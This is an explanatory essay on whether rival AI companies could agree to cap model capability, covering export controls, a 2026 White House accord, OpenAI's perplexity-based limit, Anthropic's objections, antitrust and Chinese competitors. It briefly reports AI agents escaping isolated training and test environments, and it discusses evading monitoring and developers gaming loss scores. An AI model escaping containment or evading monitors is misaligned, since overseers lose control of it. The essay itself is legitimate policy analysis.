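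China also had a substitute, though not a very good one. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its Ascend chips and, by one analyst firm's estimate, can do more computing than Nvidia's best 72-chip system of early 2025, but it uses about four times as much power. Supply was a bigger problem. Kessler, the American export control official, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A government that wants its own chip industry may accept such a shortage for a while, but a private buyer would take the H20.

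In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the computing power of the H20. The Commerce Department issued rules for these sales in January 2026, including a limit on how many chips could go to China. In February, Nvidia told investors that it had approval for small amounts but had earned nothing from them yet, and that it did not know whether China would allow the chips in.

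## Whether rival AI companies can hold a limit together

American export rules at least bind every American company at once. AI companies that set a limit for themselves would have no government to enforce it, and like Nvidia they would face foreign competitors that aren't bound by the same limits. A joint limit is attractive because a company loses fewer customers by capping its models if its rivals cap theirs too. For the same reason, a joint cap could last for years even if no customer wanted it.

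A joint limit can hold only if capability can be measured with the same result whoever does the measuring, and somebody checks that every company stays below the limit. A company must also stand to lose more than it gains by breaking the limit, and the limit must cover every developer whose model customers would accept as a substitute. The German carmakers' 250 km/h understanding came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since anyone could time a car, Porsche was the only obvious absentee, and all the participants risked a legal speed limit if the understanding collapsed.

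### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the AI companies seemed ready to try something similar. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours on one Saturday, even if it reduced growth.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Developers should monitor what their frontier models can do, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other people's systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator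 should check it again, and an independent board committee should make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

Outside audits would provide the checking that a joint limit needs. But the accord sets no cap on model capability, so a company could comply fully while building the strongest model it can. It names no penalty and creates no new legal duties, although it mentions that laws might eventually be sensible. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

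### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Two months later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the missing limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that companies should agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

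Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent broke out of an isolated training system, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a document meant to start a negotiation, but companies can't be held to a limit until it has a number.

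### What perplexity measures

The proposal does suggest a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and predicts the next three tokens, giving the ones that actually follow probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is therefore 4, meaning that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. Here the two losses are 1.39 and 0.69, and lower is better.

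overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures. The last two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
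| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The small steps add up over a long text. In a 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 gives the real text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over the training-compute thresholds in AI laws, because it reflects gains from more efficient training and they don't. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two METR researchers who welcomed the idea, one of them for this reason.

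He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If that is right, companies negotiating a limit of 0.70 would not know which abilities it would rule out or still allow.

Perplexity also cannot be used to enforce limits on specific abilities. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so filters do not change its perplexity. A limit on perplexity would restrict general ability, which is what customers miss most when it is reduced.

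### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

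Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. An industry limit on perplexity set at about GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved by late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months (range roughly 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly to closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else, so the real delay could well be shorter.

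Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Companies have had years of practice at inflating benchmark scores, and making results look worse is presumably easier.

A developer could make a model look weaker by changing how it splits up text, because the score is the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80 longer ones, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 1.00, which makes it look about as weak as GPT-3.5. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but a developer could still train less on the kind of text in the test. To catch that, an auditor would need a secret test set and access to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, which customers never see.

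Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The shift Kaplan describes resembles the result in Gan's model, where labs that had to spend more on safety competed harder in research.

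Alongside loss, he would track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to turn into a single threshold. A company that wanted a low score could train its model to do badly on those tests too.

The two companies are closer than their argument over metrics suggests. Within 12 days of each other, both published figures that AI companies normally keep secret, and Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's figures would help competitors see where the company stood.

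### Antitrust law

An agreement among AI companies to sell weaker models than they could make looks a lot like a cartel. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

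European law is no more lenient. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies were also among those behind the 250 km/h understanding, but their agreement on emissions made the public worse off.

The September statements brought a lawsuit within days. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported the claim that four labs had harmed paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the four consumers who sued rely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Four plaintiffs can't speak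 for all customers, but their complaint is a reminder that much of the burden of a joint cap falls on buyers.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that the companies want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse. The criticism has some merit, because a rule against advancing further favors the companies already in the lead.

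Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already tell genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together than the debate suggests, and that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

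The legal risk probably depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Shared tests and incident reports should be fairly safe, because they leave each company free to build what it likes. A cap on capability is legally risky because it deliberately takes away that freedom. Pachocki's version may reduce the risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each lab would adopt the common limits individually. American law generally lets a company copy a rival's public policy as long as the two haven't agreed to do so. The lawsuit may test how far companies can go in urging each other to adopt limits.

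### Developers outside the agreement

No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, and the best open-weight models come from China. These models are generally some months behind the leading American ones, though GLM-5.3 already beats Fable 5.2 at one kind of AI development work.

If Chinese developers were six months behind and the American companies stopped at today's level, the Chinese developers would catch up in six months if they kept their pace. Anyone could then download a model as capable as the capped ones, remove its safeguards and run it without telling anyone. The American companies would have to exceed the limit or lose customers.

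They might get longer than that. Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the leaders' outputs, so a halt by the leaders could slow them too. Chinese companies are also short of advanced chips. But developers who are behind would still find it easier to catch up if the leaders stopped.

OpenAI evidently sees the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, with the United States leading. The American government has so far preferred to let AI companies police themselves even at home, so a treaty that binds China seems a long way off.

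### Pledges that companies have loosened

Some AI companies have already weakened their promises about when they would stop development. The clearest case is Anthropic, which pledged in 2023 not to train models beyond certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards ready. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop even if other companies continued.

Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said governments had been slow to act and the science of judging when a model becomes dangerous was unsettled. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should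 do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised safety framework let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly announced the change and judged that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Critics can fairly say that these companies kept their pledges until keeping them became expensive. The revisions are also consistent with a company being willing to hold a limit only if its rivals do, which is how the sellers in the two-seller game sustain their caps. A conditional promise is worth more than a broken one, but it needs the same tools as a treaty, including a way to check compliance. If Anthropic can't see whether OpenAI is holding back, it has to guess, and each company has a financial reason to guess that the other has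 already cheated.

### A few leaders who fear the same accident

The strongest reason to think rivals could hold a limit together is that very few companies would have to agree. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the frontier as a race between just Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models have the same score in his comparison. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that competitors keep to an agreement when they can quickly detect cheating, which is much easier with two companies than with 20.

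These companies also have a more personal reason for restraint than most cartels, because some AI executives think a rival's accident could kill everyone, including themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each disclosed that their models got out of test environments, so the danger is no longer hypothetical to the people in charge. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a fear this great can sustain restraint if each company expects the others to share it.

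The companies' behaviour in September was mixed. OpenAI's pause suggests that fear can temporarily outweigh the desire for sales, and Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more independent, Basu reported. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of existential risk and set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

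Two leading companies are enough to start an agreement but probably not to sustain it. Google's best model was not far behind Fable 5.2 in November, and a company in that position gains the most by continuing when the leaders stop. Google would therefore have to join, and eventually so would Meta and xAI.

A limit on what companies do inside their laboratories seems easier to hold than a limit on what they sell. For example, Kaplan says companies must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. If they agreed to this limit, customers would notice little loss, and the companies would protect themselves from an accident they all fear. They would still need inspectors, because a company could break the rule for months before releasing anything that revealed it.
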